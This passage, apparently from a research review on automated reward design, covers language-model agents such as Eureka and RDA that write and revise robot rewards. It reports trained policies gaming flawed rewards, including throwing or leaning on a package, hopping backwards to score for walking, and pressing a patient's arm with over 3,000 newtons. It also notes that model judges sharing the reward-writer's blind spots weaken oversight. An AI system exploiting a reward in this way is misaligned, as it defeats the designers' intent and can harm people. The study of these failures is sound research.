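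Shi and Knox propose a more structured process. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. Someone who lists "avoid traffic", for example, might realise that the real objective is to save time. The designer then picks measurable quantities that represent the objectives, and finally fits the weights using preference questions. Shi and Knox prove that the fitting is efficient but don't test whether people write better rewards this way.

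### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can now run the trial-and-error loop themselves. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a model writes several reward programs, trains a policy on each, keeps the best program and revises it using training statistics. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026) adds visual feedback. Its agent, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks, uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask, and rewrites the reward to fix the failures it finds.

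They measured how often the robot reached the goal and, separately, how well its behaviour matched the instruction:

| Reward written by | Tabletop tasks: match | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: match | Humanoid tasks: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

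In one humanoid task, the instruction was to keep contact with a package while pushing it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. RDA's early rewards also got the package to the target, but the robot leaned its torso on the package. RDA detected this and changed the reward so that pushing earned points only while both hands touched the package. The match score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search.

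*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. It also tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward. Adding a few simple choices to RDA produced the two best methods overall, ERA-S and ERA-U. ERA-U came second even though it had no access to the benchmark score.

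More rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks. On ten robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance between the two fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in 10. Closeness to the supplied reward did not predict the benchmark score either. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the bad learned rewards were roughly ten times as far from the true reward as the good ones were. The distance may therefore be more useful for detecting a badly wrong reward than for ranking reasonable ones.

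### Who judges the behaviour

All of these checks depend on a judge, and a judge with the same blind spot as the designer will approve the designer's mistake. When two judges each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they miss it in the same cases.

In automated reward design, the models that write the reward and judge the resulting behaviour are likely to share blind spots. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards and, for RDA and ERA-U, also judged the videos. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and revise RDA's rewards and GPT-4.1, from the same company, to rate the final behaviour. Unlike Eureka, RDA had also optimised for a model's judgement of videos, so GPT-4.1's ratings favour RDA. Human ratings would have been a more independent test.

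People can miss things too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated videos of trained policies. Their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score on robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly on tasks that involve assisting a person (0.36) and on humanoid tasks (0.26). Some of what matters, such as contact force, is hard to see in a video. The raters also agreed less about whether behaviour looked natural (0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83).

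The benchmark score can't settle these disagreements, because it also fails to penalise some bad behaviour. Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies scored above 75% on the supplied reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy that hopped facing backwards got a comparable score for walking.

In the most alarming case, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the supplied reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for what patients prefer.
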